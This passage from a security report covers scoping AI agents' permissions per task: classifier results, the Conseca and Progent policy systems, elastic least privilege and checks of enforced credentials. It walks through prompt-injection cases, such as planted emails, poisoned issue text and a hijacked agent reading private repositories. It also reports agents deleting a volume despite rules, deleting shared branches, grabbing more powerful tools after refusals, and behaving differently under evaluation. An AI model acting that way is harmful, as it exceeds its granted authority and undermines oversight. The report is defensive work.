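*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested reading the task first and granting only the permissions it appears to need. A language model generated 600 requests from six departments of a fictional company and labelled each with the permissions it required. An independent expert relabelled the requests and agreed almost perfectly with the model's labels.

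The company has 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan sorts them into three risk tiers. The four permissions in the highest tier get 3 points each, the eight in the middle get 2 and the three in the lowest get 1, so an agent with all 15 has 31 points.

A permission has to pass three checks:

1. The department's role must include it.
2. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, must predict that the task needs it.
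3. It must not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending web requests.

The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests in about 14 minutes and tested it on the other 100. The classifier estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. In the recommended setting, it grants a high-risk permission only if that likelihood is at least 0.8. The threshold is 0.6 for a medium-risk permission and 0.4 for a low-risk one.

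The table shows the average result for one task:

| Checks in use | Points removed | Share of 31 | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 31 |
| Role limits | 8.65 | 27.9% | 22.35 |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 4.89 |
| Role limits and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 4.85 |
| All three | 26.15 | 84.4% | 4.85 |

The 27.9% and 84.4% figures are both measured against an agent that has every permission in the company. Many companies already limit agents by role. For them, the relevant figure is 78.3%, because the classifier removes another 17.5 points (26.15 − 8.65) of the 22.35 that roles leave.

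Most of the remaining 4.85 points were access that the tasks needed, and only 0.53 points were over-grants. A third of the over-grants came from a single permission, reading databases, which covers both harmless and confidential tables. Noyan argues that splitting such permissions into narrower ones would now help more than a better classifier.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model than RoBERTa-large, was about as accurate overall when given the list of permissions and six examples, but it made different mistakes. At the same setting, it withheld a necessary permission from 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one to 42%, compared with 21% and 23% for RoBERTa-large. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large because withholding a necessary permission gives an attacker nothing to use.

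### What the 84.4% leaves out

Role limits and the classifier together denied 23% of tasks at least one permission they needed. Because the test included only 100 tasks, the true rate for similar requests could be from about 16% to 32%.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block permissions in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and precision should be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 types. No setting met both conditions. The strictest setting reached a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. When Noyan used a fixed list instead of the classifier for outside email, precision was 0.940 and 18% of tasks still lacked a permission.

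A missing permission matters less if the agent can ask for it. If Dana gives the agent 20 tasks a day and 23% need an extra permission, she gets four or five requests a day. That's far fewer than she would get from a coding agent that asks about every command, and each request can name the missing permission. If the agent fails instead of asking, Dana will probably go back to a static token.

The headline measure also rises when permissions are wrongly removed. A system that granted nothing would remove all 31 points and score 100%. The small rise from 84.2% to 84.4% came from two tasks that were blocked because the role limit removed a permission the classifier had correctly granted. The 84.4% therefore means little without the 23%.

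None of the 600 requests was hostile, so the study doesn't measure how the system performs under attack. The training and test requests also came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned what each department usually needs instead of how to work out what a new kind of task needs. A company that adopted the classifier would have to test it on its own requests, perhaps by logging the classifier's decisions for a few weeks before letting it block anything.

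Other evidence suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to small models. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes a test called AuthBench, in which leading models had to work out which permissions a task needed before starting it. They too withheld access that tasks needed and granted unnecessary access.

### Why the forbidden combinations did so little

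The third check is meant to catch dangerous combinations of permissions, such as the lethal trifecta. Under Noyan's three rules, an agent that can read a database can't also send web requests or email outsiders, and an agent that can read an uploaded file can't also send web requests. The two database rules exempt departments whose normal work requires the combination. When a rule applies, it removes the permission to send the web request or the email.

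When applied after the classifier, these rules never removed anything in the 100 test tasks, because the classifier had already cut each task down to a few permissions with no forbidden pair among them. The rules may still be useful, since they are meant for cases where the classifier fails. They did occasionally take effect when Noyan used them after less precise classifiers, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

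Noyan then removed the classifier and applied the rules to the full role of each department. They cut the risk points of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked legitimate work:

| Department | Role's points before and after | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 to 23 | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 22 to 19 | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
| Security | 26 to 23 | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |

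The other three departments had no forbidden pair in their roles, so nothing changed for them.

The rules blocked so many tasks because a role lists everything a department might do. Every department's role includes reading uploaded files. The Data and Analytics role also includes sending web requests, so the rule against combining the two removed web requests from every task. All 28 of the department's blocked tasks needed to send a web request, but none needed to read an uploaded file. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would never have used both permissions.

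A better rule would let the agent use either half and then block the other. Noyan recommends this but hasn't tested it. The system would have to track what the agent had already done. A credential fixed at the start can't do that, but a broker that makes requests on the agent's behalf could.

### Policies that can change during a task

A prediction of permissions made at the start of a task can't cover needs that appear later. Two systems from 2025 handle this differently. Both use a language model to write rules for a task and an ordinary program to enforce them, so an injected instruction can't influence the enforcement.

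*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes rules for the agent once for each request. A model writes them using only the request and information that the developer trusts, such as the user's list of email addresses. It never receives the contents of an email, so a stranger's email can't influence the rules. If Alice asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails, the rules might let it send mail only from her account, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject, and forbid it to delete anything.

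With Conseca, an agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 office tasks, compared with 14.0 without rules and 12.2 with a fixed rule against deletion. The agent refused to forward security emails when a planted message told it to, unless the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. These are early results from a prototype, on tasks its developers wrote.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is in Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week". The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so a language model proposes letting the agent read mail and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found the right Slack account, a new rule limits its messages to that account.

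Progent applies a change automatically if it only removes permissions, but requires approval if it adds any. A program called a solver checks whether the new rules allow any action that the old ones did not. A planted instruction might cause the language model to propose a new permission, but the solver would still detect that it is new.

On AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Most of the reduction came from the first set of rules, which is based on the user's request and brought the rate down to 2.5% on its own. Only 6% of the rule changes needed approval. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every addition automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% rate therefore doesn't depend on a vigilant user, but it doesn't show how well people would judge the approval requests.

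Conseca and Progent check the agent's tool calls, not its credentials, so an agent that finds the underlying token can bypass both. An issuer could enforce some of their rules by limiting a per-task credential, for example to read access to one repository. Finer rules, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice, would often need a broker.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues, whose exposure weights appeared earlier, propose a system in which additional permissions become more expensive the more dangerous they are. They call it elastic least privilege because the agent's permissions stretch during a task and then spring back. It has five parts, shown here with the settings from their example, a user with 50 repositories:

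- **Baseline:** what the agent always has, in this case permission to read issues in two public repositories.
- **Envelope:** the most it can get without a change of policy, which is to read and write code in all 50 repositories and open pull requests.
- **Ceiling:** what it can never have, such as permission to delete a repository or all three parts of the lethal trifecta in one session.
- **Leases:** time limits on anything above the baseline, up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
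- **Budget:** 600 units, from which the issuer deducts the cost of every extra permission for as long as the agent holds it. The budget refills by 5 units a minute. If it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

The agent can see each price before it makes a request, and can return a permission early to stop paying for it. The price per minute is:

cost = closeness × the sum, over all extra permissions, of (repetition × weight)

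As before, reading has a weight of 1 and writing has a weight of 3. Closeness is the penalty described earlier, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − the share of the forbidden combination already present). It is 1.5 when the session contains one of the three parts of the trifecta and 3 when it contains two. Repetition starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently.

In the earlier build fix, the agent reads for six minutes, then reads and writes for another six. Its baseline already exposes it to issues written by strangers, so closeness starts at 1.5. Write access to the public repository gives it a way to publish information, which raises closeness to 3. Repetition for the new permission is about 1.22 because this is the agent's second request within six minutes.

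| Stage | Cost per minute | Minutes | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1.5 × (1 × 1) = 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Read and write | 3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Total | | 12 | 93 |

If the agent had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240 units.

The budget also limits a hijacked agent. With these settings, permissions above the baseline could total at most 10,810 on the simple exposure measure over 90 days, unless the owner approved more. The old static token's exposure was 432,000. This limit, too, assumes that the agent can't reach any other credential.

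In a second example, an agent summarizing public issues reads a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository after another, and the price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The ceiling stops it from publishing anything, but the weakness is that the agent can still read eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget runs out.

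Summarizing public issues doesn't require private code, but the agent could get it because its envelope stays the same for every task. A company could combine the two approaches by predicting a smaller envelope from each request and using the budget only within it. The issuer would then have refused access to the first private repository.

The ceiling can also block legitimate work. If Dana wants an agent that has read public issues and private code to publish that code, she has to approve an exception. A hijacked agent could use up the whole budget to stop the work.

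The system as a whole is untested. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate how it would behave and produced both examples with a short simulation. Their later study with Vallati tested one part of it, whether agents choose less powerful tools when they can see how powerful each one is. The tools' descriptions included a label such as "administer, cost 9/10", but the study did not enforce a budget or a ceiling.

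The labels alone had a limited effect. With them, Qwen3.5-397B made early use of powerful tools in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%, but it often tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. The share of scenarios it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. That share reached 51.1% when Parkinson and colleagues also told the model to prefer minimal permissions and to retry after a failure. Labels are easy to add and worth adding, but the issuer still has to enforce the limits.

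### Does it help that tasks arrive as text?

Noyan argues that setting permissions for each task is now practical because an agent's task is given as text that a program can read. A company can't ask an administrator to reconsider an employee's access 20 times a day, but a classifier can review an agent's access in a fraction of a second.

The argument is right about the effort of deciding which permissions a task needs. Employees' tasks often arrive as text too, in emails and tickets, but an employee would find it hard to work if their accounts changed every few minutes. An agent can wait half a second for a new credential and give it up afterwards.

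The requests in Noyan's data contained enough information to decide which permissions each task needed, since an expert could read them and choose almost the same permissions as the labels. The classifier still withheld at least one needed permission from about a fifth of the tasks. Real requests are often less clear, so the classifier would probably do worse on them.

When a request is vague, the permissions it needs depend on what the user meant. Anthropic describes a user who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If so, the task required no access to the server. In another case, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and it chose the job with the most similar name. A classifier like Noyan's could correctly predict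 that this task needs permission to cancel jobs, but that wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the classifier predicts kinds of operation, not which job the user means.

If a request has two plausible readings, the issuer should choose the one with fewer permissions and ask the user about the rest. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a system that opens a permission dialog when the agent tries something the task's wording doesn't clearly cover. These dialogs bring back approval fatigue, but a specific question such as "Delete these four branches from the server?" is easier to answer well than a general request for write access.

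**Tasks that change midway.** Dana may ask for a build fix, and the agent may find that the fault is in a library in another repository, which her request didn't mention. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the same limit in Conseca. It can't predict what a user's manager will ask for in an email, because the model that writes the rules isn't allowed to read that email.

The agent then has to request more permissions, as it does when it requests additional scope in MCP. The issuer can't tell from the request alone whether the library is really at fault or a planted comment led the agent to think so. If Dana's rules allow it, the issuer can give the agent read access to the library first, and ask her before adding write access. It should also withdraw permissions the agent no longer needs, so that the agent doesn't gradually accumulate all of them during a long task.

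**Poisoned descriptions.** Conseca and Progent both assume that the user's request is honest, which is reasonable if Dana types it herself. But if she writes "fix issue 214", her application might copy the issue into the task description to give the classifier more detail. A stranger may have written that issue and claimed in it that the fix requires access to the customer database. Noyan concedes that the classifier will grant too many permissions if someone has manipulated the description. The role limit would still apply, but in Noyan's test it left 22.35 of the 31 points.

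The same thing can happen when an agent hands work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives its parent's instruction as if a user had written it, so a hijacked parent can describe a task that Dana never requested. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction at the handoff, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user asked for.

An issuer can be stricter and predict permissions only from the words Dana typed and from facts it can check itself, such as which repository contains issue 214. A sub-agent should never get more permissions than the task Dana registered allows. The classifier will then have less information and under-grant more often, but a stranger won't be able to set the agent's permissions.

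## Testing whether least privilege is enforced

Choosing the right permissions for a task helps only if some system refuses everything else. With an enforced limit, the service refuses a forbidden call whatever the agent decides. A written limit relies on a prompt, a policy document or the agent's own restraint, so it can fail when the agent makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instruction. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume despite written rules.

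A token's scope may also go unenforced. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the authorization server records what Dana granted, but the MCP server decides whether to allow each call. If the MCP server never checks calls against the scope, granting only `issues:read` doesn't limit which calls the server allows.

### Six common measures

| Measure | What stops a forbidden call | Result |
|---|---|---|
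| An instruction in the prompt or a file such as `CLAUDE.md` | The model's choice to obey | Written |
| A company policy against giving agents personal tokens | Staff who follow it | Written |
| A permission rule in the agent's application | The application, before it runs a tool | Enforced only for calls that go through the application |
| A sandbox or container | The operating system | Enforced for files and network addresses, but not for what a token can do at a permitted address |
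| A token with narrow permissions | The service | Enforced if the service checks every call |
| A broker | The broker | Enforced if the agent can't get around it |

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code. Claude Code enforces the permission rules, while text in a prompt or in `CLAUDE.md` affects only what Claude tries to do. But, as with Conseca and Progent, the rules don't restrict another program that holds the same token.

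Coverage also varies within one product. According to the University of Vermont, Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to the built-in tool for reading files. A limit that the agent or its user can switch off is not much better than a written rule. Users can widen some of the sandbox's file access, but they can't override a refusal set by an administrator.

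Approval prompts are harder to classify. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. A prompt can block an action until someone answers, but that person's answer then determines whether the action goes ahead.

### Preparing the checks

The simplest failures seem to be common. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers that were reachable from the internet and found that 380 of them (91.8%) did not use OAuth, though servers inside a company may be better or worse. Some of the 380 used a static token or an API key instead, but the static tokens described in the study's security advisories were often predictable or empty. The tester should therefore begin by sending a request with no token and another with an empty one. Stacklok's *The MCP Security Checklist* says OAuth has been mandatory for remote servers since March 2025,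 but authorization is still optional in MCP.

The checks should run in a test environment with invented data, because a forbidden call that succeeds may delete or publish something. The environment needs the same server versions, token settings and network rules as the live system.

A script should send the forbidden calls, using the credential the agent would have. If the tester instead asks the agent to make a call and the agent declines, the tester doesn't learn whether the service would have refused it. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

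Each check also needs a permitted call that succeeds, or a call that fails because of a mistyped address could be mistaken for one blocked by access controls. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes a server that couldn't handle requests because a mismatch in the token's contents made its token check fail. Such a server would pass most of the checks below despite being unusable.

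### The six checks

1. Attempt a call outside the token's permissions. The tester gets the token for Dana's issue summary, reads the issues in a test copy of the Pacman repository, then tries to close one and to read a file in a private repository. GitHub should refuse both attempts. It may answer "not found" for the private file, so the tester should use another account to confirm that the file exists and that the issue is still open. An MCP server should return the 403 `insufficient_scope` refusal shown earlier. The client may then ask for more scope, which the tester should decline. If a wider token arrives without anyone's approval, the limit has failed even though the server refused the first call. If a forbidden call succeeds, either the token is broader than the company thought or the server skips the check. The tester should try every tool, because *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in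 Model Context Protocol Servers* also describes a project in which some paths through the code had no access check.

2. Replay an expired token. The tester sends a permitted request shortly before the token expires and again a few minutes afterwards, to allow for small differences between clocks. The rules in Model Context Protocol require a 401 refusal. Stacklok lists two likely causes of failure: the server checks the token only when a session begins, or it falls back to an API key when OAuth fails. The tester should therefore repeat the request on a connection that was already open before the expiry. With the ten-minute GitHub token, a request at 11 minutes tests whether the issuer cancelled it, because GitHub's own limit is an hour.

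3. Present a token to the wrong server. The tester sends a valid token for Tracker's MCP server to the document store's MCP server, which should answer 401. The company must control both servers, because the second one receives a working token. If the store accepts it, anyone who obtains a Tracker token may be able to open documents. Microsoft's *MCP07* advises companies to register each MCP server separately with the identity service, and to check the audience both at the network gateway and in the server's code. Two servers that share a registration may each check the audience correctly and still accept each other's tokens. To look for token passthrough, the tester can connect Tracker's test server to a dummy document store that records what it receives. The recorded token should not be Dana's. If the company ties tokens to keys, a copy sent from another machine without the key should also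 fail.

4. Revoke a token and time the refusal. A script sends a harmless permitted request every second while an administrator withdraws the grant. The result is the time from the withdrawal to the last request that succeeds. The company should repeat this about ten times and keep the longest result, since a service may store earlier decisions in several places. The refresh token should stop producing new access tokens at once. The company has to choose an acceptable delay in advance, and it may help to remember that the thief who reached the Azure vault needed five minutes. If the old token works until it expires, the withdrawal has only blocked renewals, and the company needs shorter-lived tokens or a broker. There may also be a second token behind the first. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found a further authorization step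 in 68% of 119 servers that used OAuth. The tester should withdraw each grant separately and confirm that the MCP server can no longer reach the service behind it.

5. Search the agent's environment for other credentials. A person signs in to the agent's account or container and repeats the inventory from there, including the `.env` and JSON files that Oliveira and Fiser warn about. Each credential gets a harmless test call, such as a request for the account's name. The search should find only the task's credential, or only a pass for the broker. The tester can also put a fake token in each place where Dana's inventory listed a real one. Neither a shell command nor the agent's file-reading tool should be able to open it, and both need testing because a sandbox may cover only one of them. A direct connection to a service behind the broker should fail too. If the search finds another working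 credential, the agent's effective authority is larger than the earlier checks suggested. The company should remove that credential and start again.

6. Reconstruct the person, agent and task from the logs. The tester runs two tasks at once for two different people, and one of the tasks closes an issue. A colleague who didn't watch gets only the issue's number and the time, and has to work out the rest. On GitHub, this means matching GitHub's record of the app with the issuer's record of Dana and her task. If the colleague can name only the app, an investigator would be stuck at the same point after a real incident. OWASP's *MCP08:2025* recommends drills of this kind, and also suggests tampering with the log to see whether anyone receives an alert. Companies may expect to do better than they will. Bishop Fox cites a survey in which 82% of executives felt confident that their policies protected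 against unauthorized agent actions, but only 21% had complete visibility of what their agents could access and do.

### What a clean run proves

If a tester makes 300 forbidden calls and the service refuses them all, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the service let 1% of such calls through, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After *n* forbidden calls with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n* at the same confidence level. Thirty calls therefore rule out only rates above about 10%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

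The trials have to be independent. A permission check normally gives the same answer to the same call, so sending one call 300 times is closer to a single trial. In the running example, the classic token allowed about 2,000 combinations of an operation and a resource, and the issue summary needed two. If the tester picked 300 of the other 1,998 at random and GitHub refused all 300, about 20 of the 1,998 could still be open, and an attacker needs only one. With a list this short, it is better to have a script try every combination. Random trials are more useful when the possibilities can't all be listed, such as the arguments to a tool or the moments when a token could be revoked.

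The result also covers only the kinds of call tested. If GitHub refuses 300 attempts to read private files, the tester has learned nothing about deletions, or about harmful calls that the token permits. One failure in 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, but it is more useful to find the cause, fix it and start counting again.

When several systems could refuse the same call, a refusal may come from any of them. The tester should therefore check each system alone, with the others switched off in the test environment. Noyan recommends testing backup layers this way.

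### From recording to refusing

The checks can show that limits are enforced, but the limits may still be wrong for the work. Noyan distinguishes an observe-only deployment, which logs what the system would have blocked, from an enforcing one. A company can start with an observe-only deployment and correct its limits before they stop anyone's work.

During the observing stage, the policy service chooses permissions for each task and records every call outside them, while the agent keeps using its existing credential. Someone then reviews a sample of these calls. Some will be under-grants, where the task needed a permission that the service didn't choose, and others will be calls that the task didn't need, perhaps because of an injection. The existing credential is as dangerous as before, so this stage should cover only low-risk tasks and have an end date.

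This is also a good time to compare classifiers. Noyan accepts that Claude Haiku 4.5 may suit an enforcing system better than RoBERTa-large if tasks must finish without interruption.

While the company is only observing calls, every call still goes through, so it can't see how the agent reacts to a refusal. Once refusals begin, the agent may give up or look for a more powerful tool, as many models did after failures in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The company should therefore refuse calls for only one team and a few kinds of task at first. ASD's ACSC also recommends phased deployment, in which an organisation expands an agent's access gradually and reduces it after failures.

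Four numbers help to decide when to move on:

| Number | How to count it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Under-grants | Share of tasks denied at least one permission they needed | Above the agreed limit, or concentrated in one department |
| Over-grants | Share of tasks given at least one permission they did not need | Rising while under-grants fall |
| Unused permissions | Permissions in a role or app that no task has used for 90 days | Nobody knows why they are there |
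| Time to revoke | Longest delay in the latest test | Above the agreed limit |

Noyan set a limit of 10% for under-grants, and the classifier exceeded it. To show with 95% confidence that its own under-grant rate is below 10%, a company can have at most four under-grants in a random sample of 100 tasks.

Counting over-grants takes more judgement. An unused permission might have been needed if the task had gone differently, and an agent may use a powerful permission when a weaker one would have been enough. A person should review some tasks of each kind.

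Unused permissions tend to build up unnoticed. In an example from Microsoft's *MCP02*, a team gives a read-only MCP server write access for a new feature. The team later drops the feature but leaves the permission, so an attacker who steals a developer's credentials gets write access. A company's GitHub App can also keep permissions it no longer needs, even if each task's token is narrow.

The four numbers may not show the worst sign of trouble, which is people going back to their personal tokens because the system refuses too much. Their tasks are then no longer counted, so the under-grant rate could even improve as the users with the most problems leave. To detect this, the company should compare the number of registered tasks with the activity in each service's log, and look for new personal access tokens after refusals begin. It should also investigate if people keep approving the same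 exception or approve requests within a second or two.

As each team moves over, the company should revoke that team's old tokens. It should repeat the checks whenever someone changes a server, a role or a token setting.

### What the official guidance asks for

Security agencies and OWASP recommend many of the same measures. None of them provides an acceptance test for a task's credential.

| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves unspecified |
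|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC and partners, April 2026 | Credentials that expire with the job, prompt removal of elevated rights, a policy check for each request, phased deployment | Token lifetimes, time to revoke, a test of the limits, pass marks |
| NSA, May 2026 | Denial of unneeded access at runtime, sandboxed tools, messages that expire and resist replay, detailed logs, network scans | Credentials for each task, time to revoke, an acceptance test |
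| OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, beta version | Explicit scopes, time-limited access, an identity for each agent, permission reviews, audit drills | Durations, thresholds, a task identifier in the logs |

The joint guidance, which the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, comes closest to describing a per-task credential. It recommends that organisations limit access to the exact resources, operations and time a job needs, and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Much of its advice on testing concerns the agent's behaviour, and it warns that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation nearly impossible. The credential checks avoid much of that difficulty because they test how a service responds to a request, but they don't show whether the agent will behave well within its permissions.

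The NSA recommends scanning networks for MCP servers that lack authentication or that nobody approved, and repeating the scans regularly because servers may change ports. These scans won't show whether a valid login has too much access. The NSA also criticises MCP for leaving revocation unspecified, but doesn't set a time limit for it either.

OWASP's *MCP02:2025* lists warning signs, such as shared agent accounts and tokens without an enforced expiry. It also suggests a scope that limits writing to certain branches of a repository. GitHub's tokens have no such scope, so a company would need branch rules or a broker. OWASP's recommended log fields include the agent, the session and, "if applicable", the user, but not the task. If Dana gives an agent three tasks in one session, an investigator may not be able to tell which actions belonged to which task.

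General guidance reasonably doesn't set one revocation time for everybody, since an agent that issues refunds needs a faster cut-off than one that summarises issues. But a company can't pass or fail a check until it has chosen a figure. For Dana's summary, it might require that GitHub refuse every forbidden call on the list, that the token stop working after ten minutes or within one minute of an early revocation, and that under-grants stay below 10%. Only the 10% limit comes from a published study, and Noyan chose it without testing it in a real company.
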